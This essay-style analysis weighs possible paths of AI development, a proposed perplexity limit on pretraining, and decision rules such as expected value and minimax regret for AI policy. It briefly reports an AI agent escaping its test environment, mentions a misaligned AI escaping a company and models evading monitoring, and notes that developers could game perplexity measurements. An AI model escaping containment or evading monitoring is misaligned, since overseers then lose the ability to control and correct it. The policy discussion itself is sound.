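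Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, also economists, doubt that this happens much in practice. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), they argued that the Navy's experiments were badly designed and noted that Dvorak, who had a financial interest in the layout, was the Navy's leading expert on such studies. In a 1956 study for the US government, typists who switched to Dvorak's layout needed more than 25 days of practice to regain their old speed, and then improved less with further training than typists who had stayed with QWERTY.

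Liebowitz and Margolis also argued that if a better technology exists, somebody can usually make money by getting people to switch. In Arthur's example, if the values rise evenly, B is worth 10 to a new user once it has 20 users, which is what A is worth to its first user. At the start, a company that owned B could win over the first 20 users by paying them about 63 in total, then profit from everyone who came later.

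This is a strong objection to the keyboard story, but a weaker one when a technology is inferior because it is dangerous. A typist who switches to a faster keyboard gets the benefit, but when a company switches to a safer kind of AI, most of the benefit goes to everyone else, so the company can't charge its customers for all of it. The most useful kind of AI could therefore win in the market and still be more dangerous than it needs to be.

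### The hardware lottery

The computer scientist Sara Hooker thinks something similar happens in AI research. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Hooker argues that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Researchers had most of the ideas behind deep neural networks by the end of the 1980s, but the computers of the time ran such networks badly. The networks succeeded only after researchers moved them to graphics chips, which companies had developed for video games. In one of Hooker's examples, Google used 16,000 ordinary processor cores in 2012 to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

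Companies now design chips for the calculations that neural networks need, which makes very different approaches to AI more expensive to try. Engineers' training and the software they share add to neural networks' advantage, as do language models that speed up research on language models.

But neural networks eventually won, so losing the lottery may delay an idea for decades without ruling it out forever. A large late investment can also outweigh many early ones. If an urn holds 90 red balls and 10 blue ones and a government adds 100 blue balls at once, red's share falls from 90 to 45 percent.

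How firmly AI is locked into its current path depends on how broadly we define that path. Almost all the leading companies build language models, and abandoning them would be very costly. But the same companies have changed how they train those models in the space of a year or two. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that lawmakers in the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and China were relying on the assumption that larger-scale pretraining leads to more advanced AI. By then, companies were already turning to reasoning models.

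Lock-in could also keep people off a dangerous path. If brain-like AI needed entirely new chips and data centres, the money already invested in language models would help hold it back. But Byrnes guesses that one gaming graphics card could train such a system. If he is right, most of that protection disappears, since a small group could try it without replacing existing hardware.

### Is AI's future already written?

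Mechanize's founders, Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, think people have very little choice. In their 2025 essay *The future of AI is already written*, they argue that we can't really choose between building agents that automate entire jobs and building tools that only help workers, because full automation will come anyway. In a passage that *Water Above the Ocean* quotes, they compare humanity to "a roaring stream flowing into a valley" and say that people who try to steer the stream can only delay its arrival.

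The conclusion suits their automation business. Drago's *Technocalvinism* sums up their message as "you can't beat them, so you might as well join them". MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* observes that people who predict an inevitable future earn lecture fees and book contracts from it. Drago also co-founded a business, Workshop Labs. These interests are a reason to check the evidence carefully, but they don't show that anyone is wrong.

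The essay's best evidence is simultaneous invention. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone at the US patent office on 14 February 1876. Ten years later, Charles Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way to make aluminium cheaply. If either man had given up, the world would still have had the process. Such cases suggest that once the ingredients of a useful invention exist, somebody will soon put them together.

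When several companies could make the same discovery, one company's restraint may achieve little. Suppose ten companies each have an independent 20 percent chance of discovering a powerful training method this year. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89 percent. If one company refuses to look, the chance falls only to 87 percent. If five refuse, it falls to 67 percent, and if all ten refuse, it is zero. Simultaneous invention is therefore a good reason not to rely on a single inventor's conscience, but it is weak evidence that an agreement among all of them would fail.

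The evidence is also one-sided, because a list of simultaneous inventions leaves out inventions that nobody duplicated and inventions that came late. People had wheels and suitcases for a long time before they commonly combined them. Even where an invention was bound to come, society may have chosen which version to use. *Prophets of Inevitability* attributes the success of electric refrigerators over gas ones to the electric power industry's influence on consumers, not to anything inevitable about electricity. As with the keyboard, this doesn't show that the gas version was better.

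*On Technological Determinism* (2015), by the political scientist Allan Dafoe, offers a way to tell when each side is likely to be right. Dafoe argues that economic and military competition limits society's choices. Groups that reject a technology that would make them richer or stronger tend to lose ground to groups that adopt it, so over long periods the technology spreads whether or not people want it. Where competition is weak or the technology gives little advantage, people have more freedom. Many countries ban human cloning, for instance, and lose almost no wealth or military power by doing so.

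AI is close to the other extreme, since both companies and countries expect it to give them a great advantage. Dafoe's account therefore supports Mechanize's claim that very capable AI will arrive if it is possible. It gives less support to the claim that only one kind of AI can arrive, or that it can arrive at only one speed. If two kinds are almost equally profitable, competition doesn't decide between them, so an early push toward one could determine which is developed.

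Risk arguments often depend on how and when an economy reaches full automation. It could get there through language models whose reasoning people can read or through brain-like AI whose motives nobody understands, and it could take five years or fifty. Delay may also be very valuable, because it gives safety researchers more time to work.

Even if the path were inevitable, that wouldn't be reassuring. *Water Above the Ocean* accepts a form of technological determinism and argues that this is alarming. Governments that no longer depend on their citizens' labour may have little reason to look after them, and citizens who produce nothing of economic value may have little power to make them do so. In the calculation, determinism raises P(path) towards 100 percent without changing P(D|path). *human agency at stake* also accepts that automation is inevitable, but denies that this is what limits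 human agency. If some people have far more power than others, a few could be able to choose the path while almost everybody else has no say.

### The dispute over a speed limit

In November 2026, two of the companies racing to build advanced AI were discussing how to slow down. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they could better understand and monitor their models. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, they would also agree on ways to check one another's safety claims.

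OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, backed the idea on November 30. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for "deliberate choices about the kind of world we want to build", nearly the opposite of Mechanize's view. The two executives want developers to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each limit, according to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). They didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

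They argued that developers need shared rules so that cautious companies don't fall behind, which fits Dafoe's account. OpenAI said that in September it had paused training and testing of its most capable models, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from its test environment. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks in late November. Companies can evidently slow down when they want to, but a six-week delay doesn't show that they could hold back for years while rivals continued.

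In a December 4 reply, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed shared measurements but objected to relying on this one because it covers only pretraining. The table gives the pretraining loss of four OpenAI models and their scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, as Faisal reports them. Lower loss means better text prediction.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
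|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140.

Kaplan's second objection is that developers could make a model's perplexity look worse without making the model weaker. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. Perplexity depends on the probability a model gives to the text that actually comes next. A model that never produces the letter Z gives it a probability of zero, so its perplexity on any text containing a Z is infinite, however capable the model is. An auditor would notice that trick, but might miss subtler ones.

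The third objection is that a rule restricting only pretraining could make the development path more dangerous, because companies will put more effort into reinforcement learning. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Kaplan considers this the riskier way to improve a model. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and has evidence that faulty environments contributed to some recent incidents. Byrnes and Cotra have similar worries about training by reward.

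### How far could a limit move development?

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how fast models improve when their perplexity stays the same, using data from 19 open-weight reasoning models. At a fixed perplexity, their scores on Epoch AI's index rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52 percent (with a 95 percent confidence interval of 35 to 75 percent) of the 13.3 points a year for the best such models overall. If the result carries over to the leading companies, a perplexity limit could at most halve the speed of progress.

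Ivanov is unsure that it carries over. The models in the sample came from developers who were free to improve pretraining as well as reinforcement learning. Under a limit on pretraining, those developers would move people and computers to reinforcement learning, so progress there would probably speed up, but that progress might also run out sooner without better base models to work on. Larsen and colleagues think today's base models may already be good enough for further training to turn them into superhuman AI researchers, which could then find ways to build even smarter AI despite the limit.

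Whether such a rule is worthwhile depends on how much it slows AI down and how far it shifts the path. Suppose that, without a limit, there is a 60 percent chance that progress comes mainly from pretraining, with a risk of 8 percent, and a 40 percent chance that it comes mainly from reinforcement learning, with a risk of 16 percent. Overall risk is

0.6 × 8% + 0.4 × 16% = 11.2%.

A limit gives researchers more time, which we can suppose cuts both conditional risks by a quarter, to 6 and 12 percent. If the paths kept their probabilities, overall risk would fall to 8.4 percent. But if the limit raises the probability of the reinforcement learning path to 80 percent, overall risk is

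0.2 × 6% + 0.8 × 12% = 10.8%,

and most of the benefit is gone. Above about 87 percent, the limit does more harm than good, although it makes each path safer.

These invented numbers may overstate the case against the proposal. Pachocki had already named advances outside pretraining as a problem and proposed using perplexity alongside other measurements. Even without a limit, companies had plenty of reason to invest in reinforcement learning, since Don't Worry About the Vase attributes nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 to training after pretraining. Pretraining has since sped up, so a limit would now affect a fast-moving part of development. Larsen and colleagues prefer other ways of slowing down, but they support the proposal because it would still slow progress and would create a standard that developers could later extend.

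Larsen and colleagues worry more about what happens when a limit ends. Researchers would still have an incentive to find better pretraining methods, as Lorica also mentions, and their unused discoveries would accumulate. If a company then broke the agreement, or everyone agreed to relax it, developers could apply several years of discoveries together and AI could improve very quickly. A rule that made progress gradual at first could then produce the sudden jump that Bostrom's argument assumes. Larsen and colleagues would therefore also limit research on pretraining methods, although research is harder to check than a finished model.

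Limits on computing power have the same weakness as limits on perplexity. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required companies to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. According to 凤凰网, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 were trained with fewer, including some of the most capable models of their time. Better methods had made the threshold a poor guide to what a model could do.

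Kaplan also proposes measuring how capable a model is after all its training, whether it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These measures assume less about where progress comes from, so developers couldn't escape them just by moving from pretraining to reinforcement learning. Faisal reports that Kaplan wants outside auditors to work inside the companies, because outsiders can't otherwise examine unreleased models. The audits would cover only the companies that take part, so they would miss a small group using a graphics card to develop AI from a new theory of how the cortex learns.

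## How should one act when several paths are plausible?

A measure aimed at a less likely but more dangerous path may prevent more harm than one aimed at the most likely path, and a measure that helps a little on every path may prevent more than either. People can also spread their effort across several paths, or wait for signs of which path AI is taking and then switch. O'Reilly's *What If?* describes scenario planning as imagining radically different futures, looking for "robust strategies" that would work in any of them, and watching for signs of which one is coming, or "news from the future".

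### Expected value

In the three-path example, language-model agents had a probability of 60 percent and a risk of 10 percent, brain-like AI had a probability of 25 percent and a risk of 50 percent, and anything else had a probability of 15 percent and a risk of 20 percent. Suppose a government can afford one of three measures: governing large data centres, funding theory about how to make brain-like AI safe, or strengthening general resilience, which is society's ability to withstand and recover from many kinds of disaster. The table gives invented figures for the share of the risk each measure removes.

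| Measure | Language-model agents | Brain-like AI | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre governance | 50% | 5% | 20% |
| Theory for brain-like AI | 5% | 40% | 10% |
| General resilience | 25% | 25% | 25% |

Governing data centres does little about brain-like AI here because, if Byrnes is right, a small group could train it on one graphics card.

To get a measure's *expected value*, we multiply its effect on each path by the path's probability and add up the results. The three paths contribute 6, 12.5 and 3 percentage points to overall risk, so theory removes

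0.05 × 6 + 0.40 × 12.5 + 0.10 × 3 = 5.6 points.

Resilience removes 5.4 points and data-centre governance removes 4.2. A government that planned only for the most likely path would choose data-centre governance, the worst of the three options.

If the government lowers its estimate of the chance of brain-like AI to 10 percent and raises its estimate for language-model agents to 75 percent, data-centre governance becomes the best measure. It removes 4.6 points, while resilience removes 3.9 and theory 2.7.

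### Regret

If its advisers can't agree on the probabilities, the government can compare the regrets of its options. The *regret* of an option is how much less it achieves than the best available option would have. *Minimax regret* is the rule of choosing the option whose largest regret is smallest.

| Measure | Points removed if brain-like AI has a 25% chance | Points removed if it has a 10% chance | Largest regret |
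|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre governance | 4.2 | 4.6 | 1.4 |
| Theory for brain-like AI | 5.6 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| General resilience | 5.4 | 3.9 | 0.7 |

Resilience is the best choice under minimax regret because it comes close to the best measure under both sets of probabilities, though it is not the best under either. It also has the highest expected value if the government thinks the two sets are equally likely to be right, removing 4.6 points on average, compared with 4.4 for data-centre governance and 4.1 for theory.

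Minimax regret gives a different answer if we apply it to the paths themselves. If brain-like AI comes first, theory removes 20 of the 50 points of risk and resilience removes only 12.5, so resilience has a regret of 7.5 points. Theory's largest regret is 4.5 points, on the language-model path, so the rule favors theory. It would favor theory even if brain-like AI had a one in a million chance of coming first, because the rule doesn't take into account how likely each path is. People who have rough probabilities should therefore use it only for disagreements about those probabilities.

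### Spreading effort and waiting

Splitting money between data centres and theory doesn't help if each measure's effect is proportional to its budget. An even split would remove 4.9 points with the first set of probabilities and 3.6 with the second, less than resilience would in both cases. But the first million spent on a neglected problem often achieves more than the tenth. If half the budget achieved 70 percent of a measure's effect, and the effects added up, the same split would remove 6.9 and 5.1 points, more than any single measure.

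Some of the work is neglected enough for this to matter. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues estimate that barely 50 people worldwide work on technology for verifying how other countries use their AI chips. CNAS, an American national security think tank, advised the US government in 2026 to balance near-term and long-term bets on AI.

Waiting is worthwhile if informative signs will arrive soon. Suppose the government will learn next year which set of probabilities is right, and for now considers them equally likely. If it waits, it can choose theory in one case and data centres in the other, removing (5.6 + 4.6) / 2 = 5.1 points on average, compared with 4.6 if it acts now with resilience. The advantage of waiting disappears if the delay reduces the measures' effect by more than about 9 percent.

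Waiting also requires preparation. Fist and colleagues want the government to set thresholds for dangerous automation of AI research. If AI crossed a threshold, companies would have incentives to move people and computers from the riskiest research to safety work and to spreading the benefits of existing AI. Fist and colleagues think this will be impossible unless the government starts building the necessary expertise and technology now.

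### What the numbers leave out

The example assumes that all three measures cost the same. If theory cost half as much as the others, it would be the best value even with the second set of probabilities. Resilience might also recover part of its cost. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that resilience can give a country a competitive advantage, because long-run success depends on the gains from AI minus the losses from accidents, misuse and disruption.

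The example also assumes that no measure makes things worse. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change society gradually, and in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute) they argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would do harm if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. The table would need negative numbers to represent that harm.

Measures can also fail together, as safety techniques can when they share a flaw. Data-centre governance and resilience both need a competent government, so funding both may give little more protection against total failure than funding one.

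The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* makes a related case for resilience. It argues that efforts to stop dangerous AI from spreading are brittle because they rely on a single chokepoint, whereas resilience distributes defences across society. But it explains that governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience, which requires them to get better at ordinary policymaking. A government that finds this hard may not achieve a 25 percent reduction on any path.

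The figures for "anything else" are the least reliable, since nobody can say how well a measure would work on a path nobody has described. Resilience is the measure that depends least on having such a description. With the first set of probabilities, it ranks above theory if the risk on the unlisted paths is above 30 percent instead of the assumed 20.

### Nearcasting

Many actions that would help if AI develops in one way would do harm if it develops in another. In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the funder Open Philanthropy, proposed *nearcasting*, which means working out what would make advanced AI go well on the assumption that transformative AI arrives in a world much like today's.

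Karnofsky's scenario borrows the company Magma from Cotra's essay. Magma can probably build transformative AI within a year by training a model on human feedback. It can also delay by 6 to 24 months to improve safety without a less careful rival getting there first.

A concrete scenario lets people ask what Magma should do. Karnofsky also argues that if AI arrives soon, the world will look most like the scenario and people will have the least time to react. Planning for an early arrival can therefore deserve more effort than its probability alone would justify. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that AI arrives soon and a 60 percent chance that it arrives later, with the same risk in both cases. If planning now removes 10 percent of the risk in the first case but only 2 percent in the second, because people will have time to plan again, planning for the early arrival is worth more (0.2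 × 10 = 2, against 0.6 × 2 = 1.2).

Nearcasting would miss most of what is distinctive about brain-like AI or a patchwork of many systems. Some details may be wrong even on the language-model path. Karnofsky acknowledges that the scenario implies an extremely rapid change from a familiar world to an unfamiliar one, and that reality will probably be less abrupt. The six-month delay is also doubtful, because the leading companies are so close together that one could wait that long only if its rivals were equally cautious, a possibility Karnofsky includes.

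People can correct for this by repeating the exercise as the world changes. Conclusions that stay the same over several rounds deserve more trust than those that depended on the details of one year.

### Google DeepMind's assumptions

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* combines waiting with planning for the most likely path. Each of its five assumptions leads to a practical choice.

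| Assumption | What DeepMind does as a result |
|---|---|
| Developers continue with current methods | Designs safeguards for systems that gain ability through learning and search |
| AI won't stop improving at human level | Uses AI to help people oversee AI |
| Nobody knows when powerful AI will arrive, and 2030 is plausible | Favours safeguards that it can quickly add to today's systems |
| Automated research may speed up progress | Expects to give AI more of the safety work |
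| Ability won't jump far ahead of computing power, data and research effort | Tests its approach step by step and postpones some risks |

DeepMind's case for the first assumption is partly about money and skills. The computing power used in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year from 2010 to 2024, and universities and companies have trained many people in current methods. As long as these methods succeed, investors have less reason to try others. DeepMind concedes that rising costs also increase the reward for finding a cheaper approach, and Byrnes expects brain-like AI to be one.

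It may be hard to tell when the first assumption has failed, because DeepMind defines current methods broadly, as scaling up computing power and data, using them for learning and search, and finding more efficient algorithms. A whole brain emulation would clearly fall outside this definition. Brain-like AI is harder to classify because it would also learn and search, but might need far less computing power.

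To support the last assumption, DeepMind's team looked for tasks on which models had gone from guessing to more than 90 percent correct in one step of scaling. They found only a few, and the two they describe involved a roughly tenfold or greater increase in computing power. But the assumption is about how ability grows with inputs, not with time. If AI starts doing the research, research effort could rise enormously within months, and ability could rise with it. The assumption would still be true, but people would have very little time to react.

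The plan's main advantage is that DeepMind can start using it immediately. It would miss, for example, a dangerous ability that arises from several easily copied components working together. DeepMind's defence against misuse relies on dangerous abilities appearing in the models of a few central developers, who can restrict access. If a criminal could rebuild any component without its safeguards, those restrictions would achieve little. The plan also leaves out slower, more theoretical research that might work on other paths, although it recommends that someone invest in that research.

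### Riding out whatever comes

In the Cold War, a country that could ride out a nuclear attack and still strike back had less reason to fire first. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) draw on that period in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, a paper for RAND, an American research organisation. They worry about an all-out race in which countries expect the first to reach AGI to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Under their strategy, the United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it down. The aim is to avoid disaster on the way to AGI "regardless of the course it takes".

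This strategy doesn't require anyone to predict which kind of AI will succeed or which country will build it. If it convinced governments that they could survive coming second, it would also weaken one of the main reasons to race.

The strategy still depends partly on the path, because a country can survive an attack only if its defences can withstand the attacker's weapons. That is doubtful if a single AI jumps far ahead of the others, as Bostrom's argument assumes. The strategy also focuses on conflict between countries. Deterring China would not stop a misaligned AI from escaping from an American company, though a more resilient AI industry might limit the damage.

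### Actions that nobody would regret

In September 2025, about 80 people from government, industry, universities and other organisations met in the US Capitol to discuss AGI. They disagreed about when it would arrive and how to define it, but many favoured "no-regrets" actions, which improve preparedness without requiring confident predictions. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) sets out six options for the US government based on the discussion:

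- Define advanced AI by what it can do, and choose observable signposts.
- Build the government's own capacity to test AI, and set safety standards.
- Hold war games and make plans for AI emergencies.
- Create secure channels through which companies can report incidents and new risks.
- Set up a coordination centre modelled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center.
- Work more closely with allies, especially those that help make AI chips.

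Most of these options would be useful on any of the paths. Officials who had rehearsed their response to an AI-driven cyberattack would be better prepared whether the attacker used a language model or a new kind of AI, and they would lose little by rehearsing if no attack came. But reports from leading companies and cooperation over chips would miss a small group developing brain-like AI on ordinary hardware. Several of the options also help people notice danger but don't reduce it.

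Calling a useful measure "no regrets" overstates the case, because the money and attention a government spends on it can't go to a better one. Fist and colleagues use the more modest term "low-regret" and propose five tests for such a measure. One is that it should cost little or bring clear benefits even if AI never automates AI research. Another is that it shouldn't put cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage.

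Even so, their recommendations include extending America's lead over China to gain time for managing the risks. Someone who thinks the race itself is the main danger might deeply regret that. A measure can seem low-regret only because the paths considered don't include the one where it does harm.

One safeguard is to look for actions that people who expect opposite paths both support. For *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor worked with three *AI 2027* forecasters to find where they agreed. They all supported independent audits, stronger protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. They also agreed that current AI shouldn't have autonomous control over critical systems such as nuclear weapons.

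This agreement is decent evidence that the measures make sense on both paths, but people on opposite sides can share a mistake. The group also agreed that AI would probably still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. The Navier–Stokes result has since shown this forecast was too cautious, at least for mathematics.

### Signs that should shift effort

A sign helps people choose between paths only if it is more likely on one path than on another. The Federation's signposts include AI that can automate much of research and development or work independently for long periods. Either language models or brain-like AI might do that, so seeing it would be a good reason to hurry but not to move money from one path to the other.

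Some signs may come too late to act on. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* follows 12 indicators of an AI-driven transformation of the economy, and as of July 2026 it reported no decisive evidence of one. The lab chose to measure economic effects instead of more speculative early signs, which makes its indicators more reliable but less useful as a warning.

People can also interpret the same evidence differently. AI does more and more of the research at leading AI companies. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that some observers take this as a sign that full automation is coming, while others disagree. It therefore helps to decide in advance what a result would mean. In a pilot survey, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts and ten superforecasters how much they would expect AI progress to accelerate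 after various hypothetical test results (METR, 2025).

The signs in this table would distinguish between paths better than general measures of ability do.

| Sign | What it suggests | How effort should shift |
|---|---|---|
| A system trained on a few graphics cards matches language models without imitating human writing | Brain-like AI is closer | From data-centre governance to theory |
| Language models build a very large company, or a new branch of mathematics, without human help | Language-model agents may get there first | From theory to data-centre governance |
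| Dangerous abilities appear in groups of components that anyone could rebuild | AI is developing as a patchwork | From safeguards on single models to resilience and monitoring of whole networks |
| New models make large, unexpected gains on many tasks at once | Progress is becoming discontinuous | From waiting for evidence to preparing in advance |
| Models form powerful new concepts while in use | Their goals may change after training | From checks during training to checks during use |

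The last sign matters for DeepMind's plan. The plan postpones work on goals that drift during use, because current models seemed too poor at this kind of learning, but recommends continuing to test for such learning.

A single sign can change which measure is best without making much difference to the result. Suppose the government sees something half as likely if brain-like AI will come first as it is otherwise. Its 25 percent estimate for brain-like AI should fall to

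(0.25 × 0.5) / (0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75) ≈ 14%.

If the other two paths keep their relative probabilities, data-centre governance now removes 4.5 points, resilience 4.4 and theory 3.5. A government that had put everything into theory should start moving money out of it. One that had chosen resilience would gain only about a tenth of a point by switching to data-centre governance, which may not cover the cost of dismissing one group of experts and training another. Either government should keep a few people working on brain-like AI, because that expertise would take years to rebuild if later evidence favoured that path.
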